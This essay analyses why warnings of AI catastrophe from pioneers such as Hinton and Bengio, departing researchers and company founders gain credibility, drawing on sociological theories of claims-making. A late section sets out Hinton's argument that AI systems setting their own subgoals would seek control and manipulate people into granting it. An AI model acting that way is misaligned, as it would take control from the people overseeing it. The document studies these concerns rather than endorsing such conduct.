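# AI pioneers, departing researchers and company founders as sources of warnings about AI catastrophe

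## Who has warned of AI catastrophe, and what it means to study them as claims-makers

Since 2023, scientists, company employees and company founders who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly warned that the technology could kill people on an enormous scale or escape human control. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of today's AI, announced that he had left Google. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) began with alarms raised by the industrialist Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the retired American statesman Henry Kissinger, but reported that the concerns of "insiders in the AI research community" were "attracting particular attention".

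The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* carried the same wire story. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a newsletter item from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, independently placed Hinton in a "chorus of AI insiders". These descriptions are journalists' impressions rather than measurements, but they have persisted. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, a caption in The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years* identifies Nate Soares in its headline by his former employer, although he left Google in 2014 and is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit. He has since studied how to make advanced AI behave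 as intended, which is arguably a better reason to quote him.

Why should having built AI, or having worked beside the people who build it, give a warning more weight than fame or long study does? Sociologists of social problems have asked similar questions about other subjects for decades, and they have terms for discussing them.

### Claims, claims-makers and audiences

Puttman's *Constructing a Social Problem* takes two definitions from the sociologist Joel Best. A claim is an argument that a troubling condition needs action, and a claims-maker is a person who tries to convince others of this. Best's classic example is the civil rights activists who argued that racial segregation was unacceptable and used sit-ins, boycotts and marches to press the point. A professor who signs a petition and a chief executive who publishes an essay are also claims-makers. The term is neutral, so calling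 Hinton a claims-maker does not suggest that he is wrong or making something up.

AI catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI systems or their misuse. Many warnings about AI fall outside that definition. In the same Associated Press story, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the nonprofit AI Now Institute, argued that people discussing AI's risks should think harder about whose needs they put first, because the harms that AI systems already do fall unevenly. West is also a claims-maker, with a rival claim about the same technology. Researchers who leave AI companies in protest do not always warn of catastrophe either. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* attributes her resignation to the company's advertising strategy and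 ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users.

A claims-maker's audience is whoever they are trying to convince, and most claims need several audiences. Best's model, as Puttman describes it, has six steps: claims-making, media coverage, public reaction, policymaking, implementation, and outcomes, which often prompt new claims. Reporters come early, so their preference for one sort of speaker can shape what everyone after them hears.

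Legislators joined later, and at least one now cites AI insiders as a group. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies "need to warn us" before Congress regulates the industry. Her argument rested on who was giving the warnings and how many of them there were, so she did not need to go into the technical case.

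### Explaining belief without ruling on truth

Constructionism is the sociological approach that studies how conditions come to be treated as social problems. Its best-known statement is Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse's *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). A standard classroom example shows why the approach is useful. Flat World Knowledge's *What Is a Social Problem?* points out that rape and sexual assault were very common before the 1970s, but people generally ignored them and did not regard them as a social problem. After the women's movement took up the issue, public views began to change and, as Lumen Learning adds in its version of the example, legal policymakers began to pay more attention. Since these crimes were not new, their existence alone cannot explain why views changed when they did. People can also come to see something as a problem with little or no basis. Flat World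 Knowledge's example is women going to college in the late 1800s.

The constructionist rule of agnosticism follows from cases like these. The analyst explains why a claim gains or loses support but does not judge whether it is true. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, uses Spector and Kitsuse's terms for this distinction. Analysts study a claim's "viability" (whether and how people keep it alive), not its validity.

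Spector and Kitsuse wrote of "putative" conditions, meaning supposed or alleged ones. The word marks a decision about which data to collect, and Schneider rejects some readers' view that it denies the conditions were real. Spector and Kitsuse separated the study of organised crime from the study of "the social problem of organized crime", and they had no objection to sociologists doing the first. The same distinction applies to AI. An engineer who tests whether a system will evade its operators is studying the hazard, while a sociologist who asks why Hinton's departure from Google made international news is studying the social problem, and could do so competently with any view about the hazard.

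The rule is harder to follow than it looks. In 1985 the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch accused constructionists of "ontological gerrymandering", which means treating some statements about the world as mere claims while quietly relying on others as fact. The classroom example above does this. It says that sexual assault was common all along and that only the claims changed, which is a factual statement about the condition. Schneider answers that every attempt to explain social life runs into this difficulty, and that researchers can manage it but not eliminate it. That seems right, and it suggests a modest version of the rule in which the analyst may state facts about conditions but may not use the truth of a claim to explain its success.

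Even the modest version is easy to break in two ways when the subject is AI catastrophe. Someone who fears the technology may say that people listened to Hinton because he was right. Someone who thinks the fear is overblown may say that people listened because the industry had created excitement about its products, and may then treat this as a refutation. Both use their view of the danger to explain why people listened. The catastrophe lies in the future, if it comes at all, so nobody can judge the warnings by looking at what happened. Evidence about the danger has to come from sources such as experiments on AI systems and arguments about how more capable ones would behave, not from how many people believe a warning.

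### Three kinds of AI insider

An AI insider is someone who builds or has built AI systems. Reporters use the term for people with quite different jobs and histories, and most of the prominent warnings come from three kinds of insider.

Pioneers are scientists credited with founding work in the field. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) notes that Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, a widely used method of training neural networks. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Unlike a philosopher, who may reason about machine intelligence just as well, a pioneer can say that the machines run on his or her own discoveries.

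Other warnings come from researchers who resign. Jan Leike ran OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals. He left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's (2024) *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Unlike campaigners, these researchers have seen the company's work from the inside and have given up jobs there.

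Founders who still run their companies are the third kind. Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow the development of the most capable AI. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Unlike outside critics, founders can slow at least one company themselves, and they make money if that company moves faster.

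The table lists the main cases in order of date.

| Date | Who | Kind | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer | Signs a petition for a six-month pause on powerful AI | Associated Press |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer | Announces he has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers | Associated Press |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Resigned | Leaves OpenAI and says products came before safety | Goldman and Kahn |
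| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Resigned | Leaves OpenAI without publicly blaming a safety dispute | Infobae |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Resigned | Leaves Anthropic and writes that "the world is in peril" | Entrepreneur |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Resigned | Leaves Anthropic and warns of human extinction | LBC |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Founder | Proposes slowing the most advanced AI development | Tom's Hardware |
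| October 2026 | David Robinson | Resigned | Leaves OpenAI and calls its culture broken | The Indian Express |

Some rows record a clearer warning than others. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team with Leike. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* states that he left over core disagreements about safety research. But Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) says that he never publicly attributed his departure to a specific conflict over safety, and Fortune (2025), looking back on the two exits, names only Leike as openly blaming the company's lack of concern for safety. Sutskever may well have left for safety reasons, but others have largely made on his behalf the public warning that people now associate with his exit. Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, is a milder case. Entrepreneur calls his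 letter cryptic and notes that he did not specify why he was leaving.

The three kinds also overlap and leave people out. Hinton is a pioneer who left his employer. The 2023 Associated Press story presents Musk as an industrialist commenting on AI, alongside Chomsky and Kissinger, although he had helped found OpenAI, and by 2026 he was running an AI company of his own. Current employees who are not founders fit none of the three kinds, and more of them now give warnings. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to NDTV's *Jacob's Right*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that such endorsements from current staff set this resignation apart from earlier ones.

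### Four possible sources of authority

The word "insider" covers at least four different reasons to take a speaker seriously, and all four apply to only a few of the people in the table.

Scientific standing is the most visible source of credibility. It comes from prizes and discoveries, and the pioneers have the most of it. Sociologists have long observed that audiences presume that people of higher rank know better, a pattern Howard Becker called the hierarchy of credibility. Scientists of similar standing can still disagree, though. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but in 2023 he was much more optimistic than either.

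People with inside knowledge have seen things that outsiders cannot. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, says in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but that he hears them express fear in private. An outsider, such as a philosopher, could not have reported this. Readers have to take his claim largely on trust, although Hubinger's reply gives it some support. Junior employees may have a lot of inside knowledge that famous scientists lack.

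Warnings differ in what the speaker gave up to make them. Coxon left two months before his equity in Anthropic was due to vest, according to NDTV's list of departures. An insincere person would be unlikely to give that up, so his departure is some evidence that he means what he says. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The signal may also weaken with repetition. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* records that Robinson opened his essay in The Atlantic by admitting that the public resignation has become "something of a cliché".

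Appearing free of self-interest is different from making a sacrifice to speak. A retired professor may have nothing to sell and lose little by speaking, while a researcher may give up a large salary and then start a competing company. Hinton appealed to his own freedom from self-interest in 2023, when he said that he could not discuss AI safety freely while Google paid him, and that even his praise of Google would be "much more credible" once he had left. Audiences can see a speaker's circumstances but have to guess at the motives. Coxon evidently expected his readers to suspect his, since he told them that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

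Founders have the most trouble as claims-makers because they sell the product they warn about. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train AI models, so Huang also has a financial interest in the pace of development.

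## How sociologists explain why some claims-makers are believed

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei both make money from AI, yet newspapers report what each thinks about its dangers. A data centre technician who held either man's opinions would probably never see them in print. Sociologists were already explaining differences like this in the 1960s, using prisons and hospitals as examples.

### Rank and the presumption of knowing better

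In *Whose Side Are We On?*, Howard Becker (1967) observed that people usually accused sociologists of bias for taking prisoners or patients seriously, and seldom for relying on wardens or doctors. He attributed this to a hierarchy of credibility. Wherever some people outrank others, everyone takes it for granted that those at the top have the right to say how things really are.

The presumption is partly reasonable, since the director of a hospital sees more of it than a patient does. But Becker thought it also came from manners, because well-behaved members of a group feel obliged to accept their superiors' account. Anyone who prefers the patient's version therefore looks disrespectful as well as mistaken. He added that people at the top have a particular reason to mislead, because they answer for the institution and have to explain away its failures. Becker called a person of higher rank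 a "superordinate", and Warren and Garthwaite (2017), looking back on the article after fifty years, quote his medical example, in which "physicians are the superordinates, their patients the subordinate".

The same person can rank high in one setting and low in another. Hammersley's *Which side was Becker on?* recalls Becker's example of a prison administrator who outranks the inmates but has superiors of his own. If a study relied on his account, those superiors would complain that it left out theirs. AI insiders are often in this position. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company ranks below the executives he criticises, but most newspaper readers would consider him an expert. He can therefore persuade outsiders with an argument that failed inside the company, which may be one reason to go public.

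Becker also distinguished between non-political and political situations. In a non-political situation, subordinates may privately reject the official view, but nobody organises or publicises their disagreement and the ranking goes unchallenged. The situation becomes political when subordinates mobilise against the people above them, and the two sides then no longer agree on who is credible. AI companies seem to have moved some way in this direction. Jacob Coxon had heard senior people express fear in private, and after he resigned, some current Anthropic staff publicly endorsed his warning.

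Becker told researchers to use methods impartial enough that a belief they liked could turn out to be untrue. Hammersley thinks the common reading of Becker, that sociologists should side with the people at the bottom, misses this half of the article. A reference-book entry on the *hierarchy of credibility*, for example, summarises him as arguing that it may be the sociologist's task to help "underdogs" find a voice. Becker also warned that when we trace an argument to the interests of the person who made it, "we have still not proved it false". Similarly, even if people believed Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio only because of their prizes, the warnings could still be correct.

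The sociologist Donileen Loseke brought Becker's idea into the study of social problems in her textbook *Thinking About Social Problems*. She asks why we hear so few claims when people make them all the time, and answers that people at the bottom of the hierarchy make claims but others do not listen. A historian who finds no record of complaints therefore cannot conclude that nobody complained.

Best and Harris (2013) write in *Making Sense of Social Problems* that people tend to treat a statement from a scientist or a government official as information. They are more likely to call it a mistake or a lie when the speaker has less authority. A speaker with less authority may therefore have to argue for a claim that people would accept from a scientist or an official.

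### What experts know, what they want and whom they can reach

Best (2015), in *Beyond Case Studies*, arranges claims-makers by how close they are to the problem. Victims and their relatives are closest and can describe what happened to them. People further away are more likely to base their claims on a general outlook, such as a religion, a political philosophy or professional training. Best calls these outlooks ideologies, without meaning the term as an insult.

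AI catastrophe has no victims yet, so nobody can testify about it as a crash survivor can testify about an unsafe car. AI insiders have first-hand experience of building the systems. This is closer to what Best means by professional knowledge than to first-hand experience of the danger, though audiences may confuse the two. It supports a warning of catastrophe only when combined with an argument about what future systems will do.

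Professional knowledge gives experts several advantages over other claims-makers. They can detect things that others cannot, such as a hairline fracture or a flaw in a computer program. They can also give a condition a technical name and classify it. Best notes that experts have specialised forums, such as medical journals, where doctors can present a social problem as a medical one to readers who mostly share their outlook already. He also observes that broad audiences sometimes defer to a profession whose ideas they neither share nor fully understand.

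How people define a problem often determines who deals with it. Best and Harris use the example of public drunkenness. If people regard it as a sin, the remedy might be prayer or spiritual counselling; if a crime, prison; if a disease, treatment. Each definition also brings work, money and respect to a different profession, so a doctor who argues that heavy drinking is an illness may be right and may also be increasing demand for doctors. Similarly, a computer scientist who describes AI catastrophe as an unsolved technical problem gives governments a reason to fund computer scientists.

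According to Best, case studies often explain claims by the claims-makers' values, while more critical ones concentrate on their interests. Values and interests are hard to separate because people tend to choose work they believe in. One partial test is whether people in a similar position who would not gain from the claim also make it. If they do, self-interest is probably not the main explanation. Another is whether a speaker's claims change when the speaker's interests do. Either test can provide some evidence about motive, but a sincere speaker may still be wrong.

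Best also separates claims-makers by their access to government. Policy insiders, such as a large trade association's lobbyist or a professional body that officials routinely consult, have established contacts with policymakers. They can press their case in private and may prefer to, since publicity can alert opponents. Policy outsiders lack these contacts, so they have to attract the press first, often with something dramatic, and hope the coverage reaches people in power. News archives therefore overrepresent outsiders' claims and omit much of what insiders ask for.

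Someone who works in AI can easily be an outsider in policymaking. David Robinson had overseen safety reports at OpenAI, so he knew the company's safety work about as well as anyone could. When he left, he made his case in The Atlantic. Best would expect this of someone without access to government, although people who have access also publish essays, as Amodei did. Henry Kissinger, who also raised the alarm, had never built an AI system, but as a former secretary of state he could get a hearing in Washington that most engineers could not.

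### Who gets to define the issue first

Rank also affects which question people discuss. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how Britain reacted when two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, fought at seaside resorts in the 1960s. He described a moral panic as an episode in which a society comes to see a condition or group as a threat to its values, the press portrays it in stereotypes, and "socially accredited experts" offer diagnoses and solutions. These experts are socially accredited in that other people accept them as qualified to speak, so a magistrate or a psychiatrist could explain the mods to the public without knowing much about them.

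Calling the concern about AI a moral panic would go further, because the term usually implies that a reaction is out of proportion to the threat. Cohen could at least compare newspaper stories with the damage at the resorts, but no such comparison is possible for an AI catastrophe. His observation about experts is still useful, but using the label would prejudge whether the warnings are justified, which constructionists leave open.

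*Policing the Crisis* (1978), by Stuart Hall and four colleagues, gives a fuller account of how experts get into the news. It examines why the British press of the early 1970s treated mugging as a frightening new crime. Hall and his colleagues argued that journalists have to meet deadlines and look impartial, and that the easiest way to do both is to quote people whose positions make them obvious choices, such as police chiefs, judges and ministers. These accredited sources therefore supply the first interpretation of an event, and the book calls them primary definers. Journalists put that interpretation into their own newspaper's language, and anyone who disagrees has to start by answering it.

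Suppose a police chief tells reporters that muggings are rising and that courts should pass longer sentences. A criminologist might think "mugging" is a misleading new name for several old crimes. But reporters will ask her whether muggings are rising and how long sentences should be, and if she talks about categories instead, she will sound evasive. She can still speak, but the police chief has set the questions she is expected to answer. Something similar may have happened to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute in May 2023, when a story about Hinton's alarm included her point about the harms AI already does. But one story is weak evidence, and unlike Hall's police chiefs, Hinton was leaving his institution and did not speak for it.

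The media scholar Philip Schlesinger published an influential objection in 1990. He pointed out that official sources often contradict each other, and when two ministers give reporters opposite accounts, it is unclear which of them is the primary definer. Accredited sources also have unequal access to reporters, and some brief journalists off the record, which readers of the published stories cannot see. Who has good access changes over time, and journalists sometimes challenge official accounts on their own initiative. Schlesinger concluded that researchers should study the strategies sources use to compete. On this view, a source has to win the position of primary definer and can lose it.

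The objection fits AI well. Yann LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, so scientific rank alone cannot explain whose definition prevailed. A weaker form of Hall's account still holds. Even when accredited sources compete, reporters choose most of them from a small group, and people outside that group have to respond to whatever those sources are arguing about.

### How radiologists came to discover child abuse

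A case from medicine illustrates most of these ideas. In *The 'Discovery' of Child Abuse* (1977), the sociologist Stephen Pfohl asked why American doctors and lawmakers began to treat the beating of children as a distinct problem only around 1960, though it was nothing new. He also asked why paediatric radiologists, who read children's X-rays, made the discovery when it was family doctors and emergency staff who met the injured children.

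Pfohl found four obstacles in the way of doctors who saw patients:

- Many did not know that abuse was a possible diagnosis.
- Many could not bring themselves to believe that parents would do such a thing.
- They regarded the parents as clients too, and worried about confidentiality and lawsuits.
- A report of abuse could drag them into criminal proceedings, which took time and put the outcome in other people's hands.

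Other histories support parts of this list. Crane, a historian of child protection, quotes two British surgeons who wrote in 1963 that many doctors were "reluctant to believe that such assaults on innocent babies are possible". A British Medical Journal editorial also acknowledged that doctors were unwilling to get involved in criminal proceedings. In the United States, the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe kept seeing injured children with diagnoses that Alpha Omega Alpha (2024) calls "patently absurd", and he concluded that his colleagues were in denial.

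Radiologists faced fewer of these obstacles. They worked from an image, usually without a distressed parent in front of them, and the image could contradict the parent's story. Healing bone is evidence of an earlier injury that may have left no mark on the skin. Diagnostic Imaging's *Pediatric Radiology’s Role in Child Abuse* (2016) notes that radiologists find some abuse injuries by chance, when a child is scanned for a natural illness. This describes recent practice, but it fits Pfohl's argument that the radiologists' position let them see what others missed.

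Pfohl thought that the radiologists also had something to gain. Radiology ranked low within medicine because its practitioners seldom treated patients or made life-and-death decisions. A radiologist who could detect abuse helped decide whether a child could safely go home. The new diagnosis also allied radiologists with paediatricians and psychiatrists, who had more prestige. Calling abuse a "syndrome" benefited doctors as a whole, because it made violent parents look like disturbed people in need of treatment and so kept the problem largely in medical hands and away from the police.

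The order of events suggests that seeing a problem and getting others to believe in it are separate achievements. Crane describes a series of cautious papers by radiologists from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. John Caffey wrote only that the fractures he saw "appear to be of traumatic origin". Frederic Silverman allowed that parents might injure a child deliberately and deny it. These papers attracted little notice outside radiology. Kempe, who became head of paediatrics at the University of Colorado in 1956, aged 34, organised a three-hour symposium in 1961 that included psychiatrists, social workers and judges as well as radiologists. The following year he and four co-authors, including Silverman, published "The Battered Child Syndrome" in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Between 1963 and 1967 every American state passed a law on reporting child abuse.

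Kempe's rank probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because he recalled talking about inflicted injuries for ten years while few people paid attention. He later called "battered child" a "jazzy title, designed to get physicians' attention". The combination of a prominent doctor, a coalition of professions and a memorable name seems to have succeeded where the radiologists' evidence alone had not.

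Crane's history also complicates the story about professional gain. Eye doctors, skin specialists and surgeons all argued that recognising the syndrome required their own training, which is roughly what Pfohl would expect. But Kempe wrote to a friend that "rage" at the wrong diagnoses and a wish for "intellectual honesty" had driven him, and there is no good reason to dismiss this. Jenks, in *The abuse of childhood*, argues instead that abuse has been constant in human societies and became visible because adults' view of childhood changed. If he is right, the radiologists' interests may better explain who made the discovery than why the public was ready for it.

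Kempe's wife Ruth, also a paediatrician, toured American hospitals and universities to talk about battered-child syndrome. About half of the people she met thanked her for confirming what they had suspected. The others told her that they had been in practice for years and had never seen any evidence of child abuse. This matters for warnings about AI because both groups drew their confidence from long experience, yet the second group was badly wrong.

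The abused children were at the very bottom of Becker's hierarchy. Kempe and his co-authors argued that an informed physician could learn from the bones what a child was too young or too frightened to report. Experts made the abuse credible by speaking for the children, but Crane suspects that this argument drew attention away from what children did say.

### Limits on a claims-maker's credibility

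The same person can be credible to one audience and not to another. Best divides the audience for a claim into people who share the claims-maker's outlook, people who are willing to grant the claims-maker some authority, people who are indifferent or suspicious, and committed opponents. The mix changes over time. In the early twentieth century, he writes, Protestant clergy in effect ruled on many social problems. Psychotherapists took on a similar role in the middle of the century, and economists and neuroscientists have been active more recently. AI researchers may now be receiving similar deference, but it may not last.

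Audiences can also stop believing someone, though rarely all at once. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in The Lancet that suggested a link between a common childhood vaccine and autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, and the medical regulator removed him from the medical register that year. Many parents in the anti-vaccine movement still believed him, and some saw his punishment as proof that he had told an unwelcome truth.

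Opponents who cannot discredit an expert can recruit experts of their own. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2000) found that American conservative foundations and think tanks, with the help of sympathetic scientists, worked to present global warming as harmless or even beneficial. Such a campaign can succeed without winning the scientific argument, because most people cannot judge the science themselves, and seeing experts on both sides may persuade them to wait.

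Standing in one field does not always carry over to another. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and later recommended very large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Most medical researchers rejected the advice, but the public bought a great deal of vitamin C. His prize counted for much more with people who could not check his reasoning. Philosophers of expertise, rather than sociologists of credibility, study whether it should have counted at all.

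Opponents can also try to discredit claims-makers by exposing their interests. This often persuades audiences, but it does not refute the claim. The radiologists are the clearest illustration. Even if Pfohl was right about everything they stood to gain, the fractures were real and somebody had caused them. An interest is a good reason to check a claim carefully, whether the claim comes from a founder whose company profits when people think AI is powerful or from a chip manufacturer who calls the danger a distraction.

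### The claims-makers whom sociologists overlook

Some constructionists have accused their own field of following the hierarchy of credibility while claiming to study it. Leslie Miller, who wrote about claims-making from the "underside" of society, complained that the field paid little attention to marginal groups. Most case studies deal with professionals, officials and well-organised activists, partly because these people leave speeches, reports and press coverage that researchers can easily collect.

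The critics also point out that constructionists tend to assume, without saying so, that claims-makers want recognition from the authorities, are free to speak, and will make their claims in words. None of this can be assumed of a campaigner for gay rights in Iran, who may have good reason to keep the claim from officials.

Research on AI warnings faces the same difficulty. The best-known AI insiders are celebrated scientists, well-paid researchers and chief executives. Contract workers also help build AI systems, by labelling training data or reviewing disturbing material so that a model will learn to avoid it. They may have seen failures nobody else has, but they have less money to fall back on and reporters seldom know their names. Overlooking them is unfair, and it also weakens the research. A study that includes only famous warnings cannot show that fame made people listen, because it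 leaves out the warnings that nobody noticed.

### Predictions that the AI cases can test

If Becker is right, a warning from a prize-winning pioneer should get more coverage than an equally specific one from a junior employee, even when the employee knows more about current systems. A fair comparison would need to account for differences in what the two people said and in how much other news there was that week. If little-known employees regularly drew as much attention as pioneers, then inside knowledge, or the drama of a resignation, would be influencing coverage more than rank.

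Hall's account predicts that once highly accredited people have defined the issue as extinction or loss of control, later speakers will discuss it in those terms even when they disagree. Schlesinger would expect the definition to stay in dispute as long as people of equal rank contradict each other. Audiences would then probably look for another way to choose between them, such as what each speaker has given up or stands to gain.

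Pfohl's study suggests looking at people's jobs. Early warnings are likely to come from staff who see the danger in their work and do not have to keep a customer happy, so safety researchers would probably speak out before sales teams. Specialists are also likely to warn more readily if their own field would grow as a result of being believed. Best's account suggests that AI insiders without political contacts will take their warnings to the press, while those with contacts will do more of their persuading in private, where it is much harder to study.

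## Hinton leaves Google and Bengio changes his mind

In May 2023 journalists usually gave three reasons for taking Geoffrey Hinton seriously. He was one of the most distinguished scientists in AI, he had left Google, and he had changed his mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. Scientific standing and giving up a job are familiar reasons to trust a speaker. A change of mind is another, because it is natural to ask what persuaded someone to abandon an opinion after decades.

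Yoshua Bengio's case helps to separate these reasons. His scientific standing is similar to Hinton's and he changed his mind during the same few months, but he remained a professor at the University of Montreal. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both men, stayed in his job and did not change his mind. Comparing Hinton with Bengio gives some idea of how much resigning added to the effect of Hinton's warning, though three people are too few to show what influences audiences.

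### How Hinton earned his standing

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them, loosely modelled on the cells of a brain. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, that determines how much one unit affects another. To train a network to recognise cats, programmers show it many pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths until the network usually answers correctly, without anyone giving it rules for recognising a cat.

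Backpropagation is a way to work out which strengths to adjust when a network has millions of them. The computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It changes every strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over many examples. Hinton and two colleagues described their version in a 1986 paper, as SiliconANGLE notes. After he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton credited the idea to David Rumelhart, one of those colleagues, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

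The method became commercially important much later. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognised images far better than earlier programs. Google soon approached them, and for the next decade Hinton divided his time between the company and the University of Toronto.

His reputation also comes from having been right when most of his field thought he was wrong. For decades, most AI researchers believed intelligence had to be built from logic and explicit rules. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton says he pushed neural networks for about 50 years, and that because few good universities had groups working on them, the best students who believed in the idea came to him. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio host asks Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker why Hinton matters, and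 Rothman answers that Hinton believed in the technology when nobody else did and has "ultimately been proven right".

Hinton was right that neural networks could learn difficult things, but this is only a limited reason to listen to him. People remember the lonely dissenters who won and forget the many who were mistaken. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in December 2024, he tells young researchers that most ideas that contradict everyone else's turn out to be wrong. Whether people will be able to control very capable neural networks is also a different question from whether the networks can learn, and his forecasts about AI have sometimes failed, as when he predicted in 2016 that it would soon outperform radiologists.

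### What happened in spring 2023

Hinton warned about AI while he still worked for Google. In March 2023 he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The article also describes his Google job as part-time, which many accounts of his departure left out.

Sources differ on when Hinton told Google he was leaving. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives March, while SiliconANGLE's article of 1 May gives "last month", which would be April. Both were summarising the same New York Times interview, so neither is an independent source. Either way, he had decided to leave before the publicity began. He spoke to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on the Thursday before the interview appeared.

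Most of what Hinton told the Times concerned people misusing AI. He expected so many false images and so much false text that people would be unable to tell what was true, and he worried about jobs. He also said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further, but no longer did. He wanted researchers to stop scaling up their systems until they knew whether they could control them. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year but was now racing Microsoft, and he doubted anyone could stop the race without some kind of global regulation. According to PC Gamer's *'Godfather of Deep Learning' quits Google and warns of AI dangers*, he had not wanted to criticise companies in public until he had resigned.

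Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was correcting some readers' impression that he had left to attack the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports this as a denial that he wanted to be free to criticise his former employer.

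The praise is hard to reconcile with the remark about stewardship, unless Hinton blamed competition more than the companies themselves. He said something close to this two days later at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said nobody living under capitalism can stop Google from competing with Microsoft, and that he did not think Google had done anything wrong. Some Google employees were less generous than Hinton. Popular Science mentions a Bloomberg report from that April in which they complained of "ethical lapses" in the company's AI work.

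Brown also reports that Hinton, who was 75, said he was leaving partly because of his age. This does not make his other reasons insincere, but his exit was in part a retirement, and a retirement is much weaker evidence of alarm than a resignation in protest.

### Why Hinton changed his mind about digital intelligence

Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but by 2023 he had come to suspect that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

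Part of his evidence was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hold more knowledge than a person with far fewer connections than a brain. Hinton estimated that they hold about a thousand times as much as any one person. This suggests that their learning procedure may be more efficient than the brain's, but it is not decisive. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may be why it holds more knowledge.

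His argument about copying is stronger. Engineers can run identical copies of a network on many computers and give each copy different material to study. Because the copies have the same structure, they can pool what they learn almost at once by exchanging the changes to their connection strengths. People can't share knowledge this way. If Hinton wants to teach someone quantum mechanics, he has to produce sentences, and the listener has to work out slowly what to change in his or her own head. Bengio, who found the argument persuasive, puts the capacity of spoken language at about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange trillions of numbers.

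An AI system could therefore overtake people even if its basic principles were no better than the brain's, because it could learn from far more experience. Hinton's argument that this could lead to catastrophe also depends on the system's goals. He expects that someone will eventually build systems that can set their own subgoals, which are intermediate aims that serve a larger one. Such a system would soon find that gaining more control helps with almost any aim. If it were also much more intelligent than people, it could manipulate them into giving it that control.

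Hinton's expertise supports some of these steps more than others. He knows as much as anyone about how neural networks store and share what they learn. But his claim that advanced systems would seek control is about machines that did not exist in 2023, and he reached it by reasoning that other people can examine and dispute. None of his argument depended on secrets from Google, so readers can assess it without knowing where he worked. He could have published it as an employee, had he felt free to.

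### Whistleblower, defector or convert

Hinton was not a whistleblower, because he disclosed no specific evidence of wrongdoing or danger inside Google and said the company had behaved well.

A defector leaves an organisation and then publicly criticises it or its project. The term fits Hinton better, because he left Google and then criticised the race to build more capable AI, in which Google was a leading competitor. But he exempted Google itself from this criticism, which defectors rarely do.

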